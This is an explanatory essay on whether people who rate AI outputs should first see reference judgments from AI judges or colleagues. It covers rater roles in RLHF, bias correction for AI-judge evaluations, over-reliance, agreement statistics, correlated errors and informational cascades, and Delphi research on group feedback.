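# Should human overseers see reference judgments before rating AI outputs?

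## What reference judgments are and where raters meet them

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. Raters say which of two answers is better, whether a summary leaves something out, or whether a reply could do harm. Often a colleague or an AI judge (an AI system that rates AI outputs) has already assessed the same output. An earlier assessment that the rater sees is a reference judgment, and a rating given without seeing one is a blind rating.

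Suppose a rater must judge whether this sentence from a chatbot's answer is accurate: "The Suez Canal stayed shut for five years after the war of 1967." The sentence is false, since the canal was shut for eight years, and the rater half remembers that it was longer than five. The screen could show only the sentence and a search box. It could also show that an AI judge rated the sentence inaccurate, that the judge's confidence was 70%, that two colleagues rated the sentence accurate, or that about one in ten such sentences is false. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of AI-assisted fact verification, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters this kind of task and varied what the screen showed.

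### What a rater learns from each kind of reference

A verdict is a judgment about the specific item being rated. If the AI judge's verdict is "inaccurate", the rater learns what the judge decided but not how close the call was. Colleagues' verdicts have the same form, but several of them together also give a rough idea of how contested the item is, since a five-to-four vote shows more disagreement than a nine-to-none vote. The Delphi method relies on references of this sort. In it, a panel of experts sees a summary of its own anonymous answers and then revises them.

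Confidence is the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict, so it too is about the item. Researchers can get this number from an AI system in several ways. Jain and colleagues ran their AI judge 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with a faulty format, took the most common rating as the verdict, and used the share of remaining runs that agreed with it as the confidence. A confidence of 62% means that 38% of the valid runs gave a different rating.

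The base rate is the share of items in a pool that have the property in question, such as being false. A rater told that one in ten sentences is false sees the same figure on every screen, because it describes the whole pool. A rater who knew nothing else would pass every sentence and be right nine times in ten, but would catch no errors. The base rate also affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. Suppose an AI judge correctly classifies 80% of the false sentences and 80% of the accurate ones. If half the pool is false, 80% of the sentences it marks as false are false. If one in ten is false, then out of 1,000 sentences the judge correctly marks 80 of the 100 false ones and wrongly marks 180 of the 900 accurate ones, so only 31% of its warnings are right.

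*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, similarly distinguishes an AI system's predictions, and information about a single prediction, from information about the whole system and its training data. A judge's overall track record belongs in the second group. *Why not both?* (2023) gives a reason to want both kinds of information: a model may be 80% confident in a prediction even though its predictions of that class are right only half the time.

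Evidence differs from a reference judgment because it doesn't include a verdict. If raters see a quoted passage saying that the canal reopened in 1975, they still have to do the subtraction and judge the sentence themselves. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a person or system chose the passage and that choice can favor one verdict. An AI judge's written reasoning is closer to a verdict, because a reader can usually tell which conclusion it will reach.

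### Three uses of ratings

Some ratings become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank several outputs, and the developers combine the rankings when more than one person ranked the same outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs the way the raters would. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

Whether raters should see a reference depends on their role, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers' worked examples are then instructions, and a rater who departs from them has made a mistake. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked this way, with researchers writing the labelling instructions and answering questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Raters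 may instead supply evidence the designers lack, and showing them a designer's answer dilutes that evidence. Finally, raters may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne counts worked examples among the devices that suppress the independence this third role requires.

Ratings also measure models and AI judges. A developer who wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct can have an AI judge grade ten thousand of them and have people grade a few hundred of the same kind, to find out how often the judge errs. The human labels serve here as ground truth, the labels everyone treats as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build on an old correction from medical screening. Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and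 q₀ for the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. On average the judge then passes a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge scores a model that is right half the time at 0.60, and the formula corrects this to 0.50.

Now suppose the people see the judge's verdict first and adopt it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. With 200 answers, half of them correct, their labels put q₁ at about 0.95 and q₀ at about 0.83. These estimates make the judge look better than it is, so the "corrected" score comes out at 0.55 instead of the true 0.50. The correction removes only half of the judge's error.

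This is why studies that check an AI judge against people often hide its verdicts from the raters. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the raters could not see the judge's labels or one another's. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored people's submissions using the judge's rubrics but without seeing its scores.

The remaining use is deciding what to do with a single output, such as whether a piece of AI-written code enters a product or whether an official acts on a system's recommendation. Law is starting to require people in this position. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while these are in use, from December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. It also calls for overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. For remote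 biometric identification, with some exceptions, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Practitioners seem to share the concern. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 people about code review, respondents said that before approving AI-written changes they put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations, though the survey did not observe their reviews.

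For a single decision, getting the verdict right matters most, and a good reference can help. An editor about to publish the Suez sentence would surely want to know that an AI judge had marked it as inaccurate. A researcher using the same sentence to estimate how often that judge errs has to hide the judge's verdict from the rater. The editor's case is less simple if the publisher employs the editor to check the AI systems, because an AI judge may share the blind spots of the system that wrote the sentence.

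### Calibration, reliance and agreement

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 verdicts given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the judge is overconfident, and a rater who trusts its stated confidence will follow its verdicts too readily. A judge can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gives every yes-or-no verdict with 50% confidence and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts are no more useful than coin flips.

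Over-reliance means following a reference when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. If the AI judge is wrong on 100 sentences, and raters working alone get 70 of them right while raters who see its verdict get 55 right, over-reliance has caused 15 errors. Under-reliance means failing to follow a reference that is right. If raters see a correct verdict on 100 sentences and still get 15 wrong, those 15 errors are due to under-reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that both terms describe what people do, because a rater can distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

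Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that the older practice is to count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. Under that rule, a rater who believed the Suez sentence before seeing an AI judge pass it has over-relied, even though the judge did not change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only raters who answer correctly at first and then switch after seeing wrong advice. This requires recording a first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments did in at least some conditions. Jain and colleagues do not need a first answer because they compare raters who see the AI's output with a separate group who do not. Over-reliance rates from studies that use different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

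Agreement between raters is, in its simplest form, the share of items on which two of them give the same label, such as 93 out of 100. The trouble is that people also agree by luck, and they do so very often when nearly every item deserves the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a person and an AI judge agreed on 93 of 100 items, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected. Chance agreement was 50%, so kappa was 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and an AI judge agreed on 122 of 130 items, a slightly higher rate of 93.8%. But people answered "yes" on 122 of the 130 items, and the judge did the same on almost all of them, so chance alone would give about 92.5% agreement,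 and kappa was 0.18. The judge identified only one of the eight items that people did not mark "yes". *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a Microsoft study with blind human labels, balanced its sample between passes and failures to avoid this effect.

Kappa does not correct for the effect of a shared reference. Two raters who have both seen the same verdict may agree more often without either being more accurate, and a project manager who looks only at kappa would mistake this for an improvement. Many projects do not even report agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods.

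### The case for showing references and the case for blind rating

In her blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz writes that most evaluation tools that involve people either have them correct a score the AI judge has already given or have them grade first, without seeing the judge's score, and she is unhappy with both approaches.

The argument for showing references begins with the difficulty of rating. Dietz (2026) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that blind raters have no support, and that they get tired, miss details, and shift their criteria as they go. Rating also gets harder as AI systems improve, and a rater who can no longer check an answer may reward the one that merely looks good. A reference is information about the item, so seeing it can only help an ideal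 reasoner who knows how reliable it is and can weigh it accordingly or ignore it. If the AI judge is right nine times in ten and the rater seven times in ten, hiding the judge's verdict means accepting mistakes that seeing it would have prevented.

The argument for blind rating is that a second opinion is valuable because it could have differed from the first. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and half the sentences in the pool are false. If both say "inaccurate", the probability that the sentence is false is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the second rater just copies the first, the probability is still 80%, although the record shows two votes. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call the extreme case the rubber-stamp effect: people approve an AI judge's labels without scrutiny, and the result still passes for human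 judgment. A tired person on the four-hundredth sentence of the day might do this, though the ideal reasoner in the argument for showing never would. After blind rating, whoever collects the ratings can still combine them with the AI judge's verdict, by a vote or a formula. But once a rater has seen the verdict, nobody can recover the answer that the rater would have given alone.

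## How a shared reference can improve each rating and worsen the average

### One rater and free information

By a theorem of decision theory, seeing a reference never worsens an ideal reasoner's expected result. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of it in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Suppose a rater has to pass or reject an output. Without seeing the reference's verdict, the rater must pick the same action whatever that verdict is. A rater who sees it can pick the best action for each possible verdict, and can still pick the same action every time. The expected result is therefore at least as good, and it is better if different verdicts call for different actions.

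The theorem holds on average, so a reference can still mislead the rater about a particular output. It also assumes that consulting the reference takes no time or effort, that the rater updates by Bayes' rule, and that nobody else's decision depends on the rater's.

Suppose 20% of the outputs in a pool are faulty, so the odds that a given output is faulty are 1 to 4. The rater finds a date that looks wrong. If such a finding is four times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones, the rater applies Bayes' rule and multiplies the odds by four, which gives 4 to 4, or 50%. The rater then sees that the AI judge's verdict is also "faulty", a verdict it gives four times as often for faulty outputs as for sound ones. If the two signals are independent given the truth, the rater multiplies by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. Independence means that, among faulty outputs and also among sound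 ones, the judge's verdict is no more likely to be "faulty" when the rater has found something.

Now suppose the judge reacted only to the same date. Its verdict adds nothing to what the rater already knew, so the right answer is still 50%. A rater who multiplies the odds by four anyway has counted one piece of evidence twice. For example, an editor who cuts a sentence only if it is at least 70% likely to be false should keep all such sentences, but double counting would lead the editor to cut them all, including the half that are true.

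Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, because a judge and a rater looking at the same text will notice some of the same things. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) calls ignoring this overlap signal dependence neglect and shows that it can even move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of the outputs in a pool are faulty, and the judge reports a 40% probability that this one is. If the judge usually reports 70% for outputs with such a suspicious date, then 40% means that something else in the output counts in its favor, and the rater should become less suspicious. A rater who ignores the overlap becomes more suspicious, because 40% is higher than 20%. In an interview with Krass (2025), published as *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggested that one remedy is to train AI tools to focus on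 information that the person is not already using, even if the tool is then less accurate by itself.

### Sixteen raters and one reference

The theorem is about a single decision maker, but developers often average several ratings of the same output. Suppose raters score a chatbot's answer on a 20-point scale, and each rater's score is typically off by two points, which is an error variance of 4. An AI judge's score is typically off by one point, an error variance of 1. A rater who sees the judge's score reports

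(1 − w) × own estimate + w × reference,

where w is the weight on the reference. If the errors are unbiased (they average out to zero over many outputs) and independent of each other, the expected squared error of the report is

(1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 1.

The best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. It cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, so seeing the reference makes a lone rater much more accurate.

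If 16 raters do this with the same reference and we average their reports, their own errors largely cancel because they are independent, so that part shrinks from 0.16 to 0.16 / 16 = 0.01. The judge's error is the same in all 16 reports, so its 0.64 remains. The expected squared error of the average is 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65, compared with 4 / 16 = 0.25 if the raters had stayed blind. The reference therefore cuts the expected squared error of each rating to a fifth but makes that of the average 2.6 times as large.

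Combining the judge's score with the blind ratings afterwards avoids this. The average of the 16 blind ratings has an error variance of 0.25 and the reference has 1, so the best weight on the reference is now 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the expected squared error is 0.20. The same calculation for panels of other sizes gives these errors:

| Raters | Blind average | Average when all saw the reference | Blind average combined with the reference afterwards |
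|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

With fewer than six raters, showing them the reference gives a more accurate average than plain blind averaging. Collecting blind ratings and combining them with the reference afterwards is at least as accurate for any number of raters, because the weight on the reference can fall as the number of raters grows. When each rater combines the reference with their own judgment, the reference keeps a weight of 0.8 in the average however many raters there are. Checking individual ratings against ground truth would not reveal this problem, because individual ratings do become more accurate.

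If every rater used a weight of exactly 0.8, developers could show the reference and later recover the blind estimates with simple algebra. In practice nobody knows the weights, and they surely differ from rater to rater. Palley and Soll proposed a way around this in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average estimate of the others. People with private information expect the others to lean more on what everyone knows, so the average prediction lies closer to the shared information than the average estimate does. The gap between the two shows which way to correct. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by twice the gap. In Rilling's model, this is guaranteed to be no worse on average than leaving a large crowd's estimates alone. It beat the simple average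 in all twelve sets of experimental data Rilling tried, though it reduced the typical error by only 9% for guesses of the calories in pictured food. If the raters predict one another as well as the model assumes, it would reduce the error in the 16-rater example from 0.65 to about 0.30, which is still worse than never showing them the reference.

### When raters share a bias

This result depends on the raters' errors being unbiased and independent. Suppose instead that all 16 raters score long answers one point too high and the AI judge does not. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias, so the expected squared error of the blind average rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Raters who put a weight of 0.8 on the judge's score keep only a fifth of their bias, and the expected squared error of their average is 0.69. At that weight, showing the reference makes the average more accurate whenever the shared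 bias exceeds about 0.65 points, a third of one rater's typical error.

Showing raters the reference first also gives a lower error than combining it with their ratings afterwards at the old weight of 0.2, which gives 0.84. A developer who knew the size of the bias would raise that weight to 0.56 and get an error of 0.56, lower than either. But detecting a shared bias requires some items with trustworthy ground truth, and a project without any may not know whether its raters share one. If the judge has the same bias as the raters, neither method removes it.

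The reference seems to have helped in this way in an experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had 336 medical trainees classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant, then computed how every possible group of three would have voted. Trainees who never had AI help were right 67.8% of the time, and majorities of three were right 70.5% of the time. Majorities would have been right 75.6% of the time if errors had been independent, so the trainees were making many of the same mistakes. Among trainees who saw an AI system's prediction with each scan, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and majorities 82.6%, compared with 84.9% if errors had been independent. The shared reference more than halved the gap between the actual majorities and those expected from independent errors, from 5.1 points to 2.3.

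Novices fresh from the same lecture may well misread scans in the same way, and an AI system that errs on different scans makes those shared errors less common. The result is weaker evidence about experienced raters or large panels. The assisted majorities did no better than the AI system alone, which was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%). The study also compared the assisted groups with groups that had no AI prediction, not with groups whose blind votes were combined with the prediction afterwards.

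He and colleagues also gave some trainees AI help only in a workshop before the task. Working without it, these trainees were right 71.0% of the time, more often than trainees who had no AI help. But their majority answers were 6.4 points less accurate than they would have been if the trainees' errors had been independent. Raters who learned from the same AI system can therefore share errors even when they rate blind.

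### How many raters a panel is worth

A single number can express how much independence a panel has left. If n raters have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is r, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. This is the effective number of raters. Five raters with an error correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.6 they are worth about 1.5. Adding raters helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand raters are worth fewer than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind for sources of information in general.

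In the 16-rater example, each report has an error variance of 0.80, of which 0.64 comes from the reference's error. The correlation between the reports' errors is therefore 0.8, and averaging all 16 is only as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent reports. Each report is more accurate than a blind rating, but averaging 16 of them adds very little accuracy.

Blind raters are not fully independent either, since some items are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that ten people judging how two sentences relate are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Kohli simulated each group of ten by drawing labels at random from the 100 that each item had received, so the estimate reflects differences in difficulty between items but not habits that particular raters share.

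The same formula applies to the reference when it summarizes the votes of several AI judges. Kohli's nine judges, from seven developers, had an average error correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of the items, compared with 94% for simulated independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right more than 99.9% of the time. Picking judges from different developers did not solve the problem, because each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for another panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The models in Kohli's panel are no longer the newest, and the correlations may have changed. Still,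 a rater who sees "nine out of nine AI judges say faulty" should treat it as roughly two independent votes.

### Raters who see earlier verdicts

Raters may also work one after another, with each seeing the earlier verdicts. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this kind of sequence. Suppose raters are judging a faulty output from a pool in which half the outputs are faulty. Each rater's own reading is right 70% of the time, and later raters see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

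Ana goes first, misreads the output as sound, and records "sound". Ben reads it as faulty, but his reading and Ana's are equally reliable and cancel out, so he tosses a coin and records "sound". Chloe also reads the output as faulty, but she sees two verdicts of "sound" and doesn't know that Ben tossed a coin. Ana's verdict favors "sound" by 7 to 3, which exactly cancels Chloe's own reading. Ben's verdict is weaker evidence, because after Ana's "sound" he would have recorded "sound" 85% of the time if the output were sound and 65% of the time if it were faulty. It still raises Chloe's probability that the output is sound from 50% to 57%, so she records "sound".

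Dev comes next and learns nothing from Chloe's verdict, because she would have recorded "sound" whatever she had read. He is in the same position, so he also records "sound" whatever he reads, and so does everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, in which each rater reasons correctly but ignores their own reading. Twenty raters could pass the output even though 19 of them read it as faulty. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) includes a similar example, in which 99 of 100 diners have information favoring one restaurant but all 100 eat at the other.

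If each rater's own reading is right 70% of the time, a long sequence of raters ends in a wrong cascade about 25% of the time, so the final verdict is hardly better than one rater's. If 15 blind raters had the same skill and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 95% of the time.

An AI judge that goes first can have the same effect even if the raters never see one another's ratings. If the judge is right 71% of the time and each rater 70%, each rater does best by copying the judge. Each then gains one percentage point, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 15 raters falls from 95% to 71%. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if the first verdict is slightly less reliable than the raters' own readings, the next rater relies on their own reading, and later raters learn something from it. They suggest it may be better for the best-informed people to decide last.

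Banerjee describes the problem as a harm that each person does to those who come later. Chloe loses nothing by following Ana and Ben, but Dev never learns what her own reading was. Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their place in the sequence may all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. These results support some blind rating even when every rater is perfectly rational.

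Cascades are also fragile, because a long run of identical verdicts contains the information of only one or two readings. In one calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, with a thousand people whose readings were each right 75% of the time, the chance of ending in the correct cascade was 81%. It rose to 98% when everyone received, on average, ten pieces of fresh evidence, each no better than one person's reading. Showing later raters what earlier raters had found, instead of just their verdicts, would also prevent a permanent cascade, since contrary findings could accumulate until they outweighed the early ones.

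### How real raters depart from the ideal

Real raters differ from these ideal ones in how much weight they give a reference, how much effort they make after seeing it, and how much independence they lose.

Giving a reference too little weight mostly wastes information. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person who underweights an AI prediction, but makes no other mistake, never does worse for having seen it. The radiologists in their experiment took the AI's evidence at only about a quarter of its face value, but they also made a second mistake, double counting. Giving a reference too much weight can do direct harm. If the judge's error variance in the scoring example is really 9, but a rater believes it is 1 and gives the judge a weight of 0.8, the rater's expected squared error is 5.9, compared with 4 without the reference. Underweighting can help a panel, though. If each of the 16 raters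 gave an accurate reference a weight of only 0.2, their individual error would be 2.60, far above the 0.80 they could have achieved, but their average would have the lowest possible error, 0.20.

The theorem takes the rater's own information as given, but a rater who expects the judge to be right may read less carefully. This would barely show in the ratings. If the error variance of the raters' own estimates doubles to 8, the error of a single report rises only from 0.80 to 0.96, because most of each report comes from the reference. But less careful raters are also less able to catch the judge's mistakes. A reference need not make raters less careful. The radiologists, for example, took about 4% longer with AI help than without it.

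Raters can lose their independence without anyone making a mistake, as in the scoring example, where every rater used the right weight. Experiments on groups have measured how far people move toward one another's answers. But a reference can also change what raters look at. If the judge flags a date, all 16 raters may check the date and miss the same misspelled name. Suppose this raises the correlation between their own errors from 0 to 0.5. Even if the developers could then subtract the reference perfectly, the average of what remained would have an expected squared error of 2.1, compared with 0.25 for blind raters.

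## Showing raters what other people answered

The example of the 16 raters was based on the assumption that everyone gives a reference the same, ideal weight. Since the 1960s, researchers have measured what people actually do when they see other people's answers and can change their own. In most of these experiments, participants estimate a number, such as a company's next profit or the calories in a meal, so that researchers can later check whether the group got closer to the true number.

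### The Delphi procedure

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions on which nobody has solid data. A coordinator sends the same questions to every member of a panel, and the members answer alone. The coordinator then shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers. The members may then revise their answers, and the coordinator can repeat the cycle. The median of the last round is the panel's answer.

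Suppose five raters score a chatbot's answer on a 20-point scale and give it 6, 9, 11, 12 and 17. They then learn that the median is 11 and that the middle half of the scores runs from 9 to 12. The rater who gave 6 moves up to 9, the one who gave 17 moves down to 12, and the others keep their scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 11 points to 3, but the median is still 11, so the raters agree more even though the panel's answer is no more or less accurate than before.

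This narrowing is the procedure's most dependable effect. According to RAND's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), it happens mainly between the first and second rounds. The designers did not want to force agreement, though. Dalkey explains in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of dominant members, and that taking a median reduces the pressure to conform because the panel can finish even if its members still disagree widely.

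### What feedback did at RAND

Dalkey's experiments used 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Participants could not look anything up, and their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

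For 220 questions, Dalkey compared the median answer before feedback with the median after it. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions (40%), did not change on 80 (36%) and moved away on 51 (23%). None of the 11 groups had more medians move away from the truth than toward it. But the medians improved only slightly, much less than the spread of answers narrowed.

Dalkey also compared Delphi with group discussion. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students alternated between the two methods. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7, a difference Dalkey does not consider statistically significant. In another, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed each question in groups of two or three before answering a final time. Feedback improved the median on 8 questions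 and worsened it on 4, while discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8.

This is weak evidence against discussion, and later work has not strengthened it much. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe had 227 people answer ten factual questions, with 11 groups for each method, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and did equally well on the other eight. No group member held information the others needed, so the meetings had little to add.

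Gene Rowe and George Wright counted results across studies in their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi panels beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They beat "statistical groups", whose members don't interact and whose answers are averaged, in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. A count like this gives a tiny advantage the same weight as a large one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

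### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

When a panel sees a summary and answers again, its answers may change because of the summary or because it has thought about the question a second time. To separate these effects, Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour. Dalkey and Bernice Brown later ran the procedure on short-range forecasts, as described in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971). The table shows how the medians changed from the first answer to the second.

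| Experiment | Closer to the truth | Unchanged | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac questions, with feedback | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Second answer a day later, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Parallel group, with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Second answer half an hour later, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Short-range forecasts, with feedback | 45 | 69 | 14 |

Dalkey concluded that thinking again does nothing by itself, and that the same groups improved once they received feedback. But in the half-hour group, nine medians got better and five got worse, compared with six better and six worse in the other group. With 20 questions per group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

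Rowe and Wright reached a different result in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Their participants forecast economic and political events under three conditions, one without feedback, and accuracy rose in all three. So part of a Delphi panel's gain can come from answering the same questions again, at least when people forecast events they have read about and may remember more on a second try. Comparing a panel's first and last rounds cannot show how large that part is.

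A pair of tables in Dalkey and Brown gives another reason to doubt the almanac results. They sort 148 almanac questions by whether the group's first median was too low or too high. Of the 110 medians that were too low, 78 got better after feedback. Of the 38 that were too high, only 10 got better and 28 got worse. If the medians that got worse moved away from the truth instead of overshooting it, then medians rose 71% of the time when they were too low and 74% of the time when they were already too high, so the direction of the change had nothing to do with where the truth was. The groups drifted upwards, and this helped because most of them had started too low. Raising every median a little would have improved more of them.

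The forecasts do not have this problem. In that experiment, 151 students in eight groups predicted demographic, economic and political figures up to six months ahead, and 32 of the 40 questions had usable answers. Feedback, or the second look, moved these groups towards the truth, as 31 of the 41 medians that were too low rose and 14 of the 18 that were too high fell. Dalkey and Brown had no explanation for the difference between the two kinds of question. The gain was modest for both kinds, since the average error of their comparison groups fell by about 4% to 5%.

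Adding a relevant fact to the summary helped much more. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) found that it made answers significantly more accurate and that people changed more of them. Telling each person where their own answer ranked in the group brought no improvement over the median and quartiles. Dalkey and Brown give figures for a series of experiments with an added fact, measuring error as the logarithm of the ratio between the median and the truth. The average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81, equivalent to the median being off by a factor of about 3.6 before and about 2.2 after. In the comparison groups, which saw only the usual summary, it fell from 1.20 to 1.14.

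Such a fact is evidence, not a reference judgment. It adds information that the panel as a whole did not have, whereas a median only summarizes the answers its members already gave.

Results conflict on whether showing people each other's reasons improves accuracy. Dalkey asked members with unusual answers to explain themselves, passed the explanations on, and found no gain over showing medians and quartiles alone. The blog post *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of Delphi research, describes an experiment that compared simple repetition, showing means and medians, and showing reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most with reasons, although people who saw them were less likely to change their forecasts. The two results may be compatible. Dalkey's participants saw the reasons next to a median, so they could move toward it even if the reasons didn't convince them,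 while people who see only reasons have to be persuaded. Dalkey's students were also guessing, so their reasons may have contained little that others could use.

### Who changes their mind

In the example of the five scores, the median stayed at 11 because nobody crossed it. If people only move towards the median, it cannot change, and neither can its accuracy. The median can therefore improve only if some people move further than conformity would take them, and in the right direction.

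Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be closer to both the median and the truth. This difference is enough to improve a group's mean, though not necessarily its median. Suppose the right score is 8, and three raters average 8 while three others average 16, so the group's mean is 12. If the first three keep their scores and the others move halfway towards the mean, to 14, the group's mean falls to 11. It is now more accurate because the raters who kept their scores were right, even though nobody learned anything about the answer being rated. If the right score had been 16, the same movement would have made the mean less accurate.

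The effect of showing raters other people's answers depends on whether those who keep their own answers are the more accurate ones. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment supports the view that they tend to be, which the Delphi literature calls the theory of errors. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) modeled how strongly each person moves towards other people's estimates and used this to identify those who resist, as a way to improve the group's estimate. A rating project could do this only if it had first recorded a blind rating from everyone, and it would also have to check that the raters who resisted were more accurate.

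How far people move their answers depends much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth. Dalkey found both effects, and described them as a strong "pull of the median" and a weak pull of the true answer. As a result, the groups converged too much. In the forecasting experiment, error fell, but the spread of answers fell proportionally more, so the ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. A narrow spread was a fair sign that a group was close to the truth before feedback, but a poorer one afterwards, because members were partly agreeing with the summary of the group's answers.

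People are less easily swayed when the answer is yes or no. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people to make ten short-term yes-or-no forecasts, then showed them between 6 and 18 other answers, each with a reason. The researchers arranged these so that two-thirds always contradicted the participant's own answer. Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out.

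The study's design partly explains the lack of a net gain. All participants faced a majority that disagreed with them, even when they were right, so only the reasons could point to the truth, not the vote count. On eight of the ten questions, most participants had also started with the right answer. If more people start out right than wrong, and equal numbers of each switch, those who were wrong switch at a higher rate. On a real panel where most members were right, only the wrong minority would have been under this pressure. Wright and Rowe's view in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* is that a change of mind after hearing from a group is most likely to be appropriate when the members differ from one another and the procedure protects minority opinions.

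### The dispute over conformity

The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether seeing other people's answers harms a crowd's judgment. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about geography and crime statistics, five times each. Between rounds, the students saw nothing on two of the questions, the average of the group's previous answers on two, and everyone's previous answers on the other two. The experimenters paid for accuracy in every round, so students earned nothing for simply agreeing with the others.

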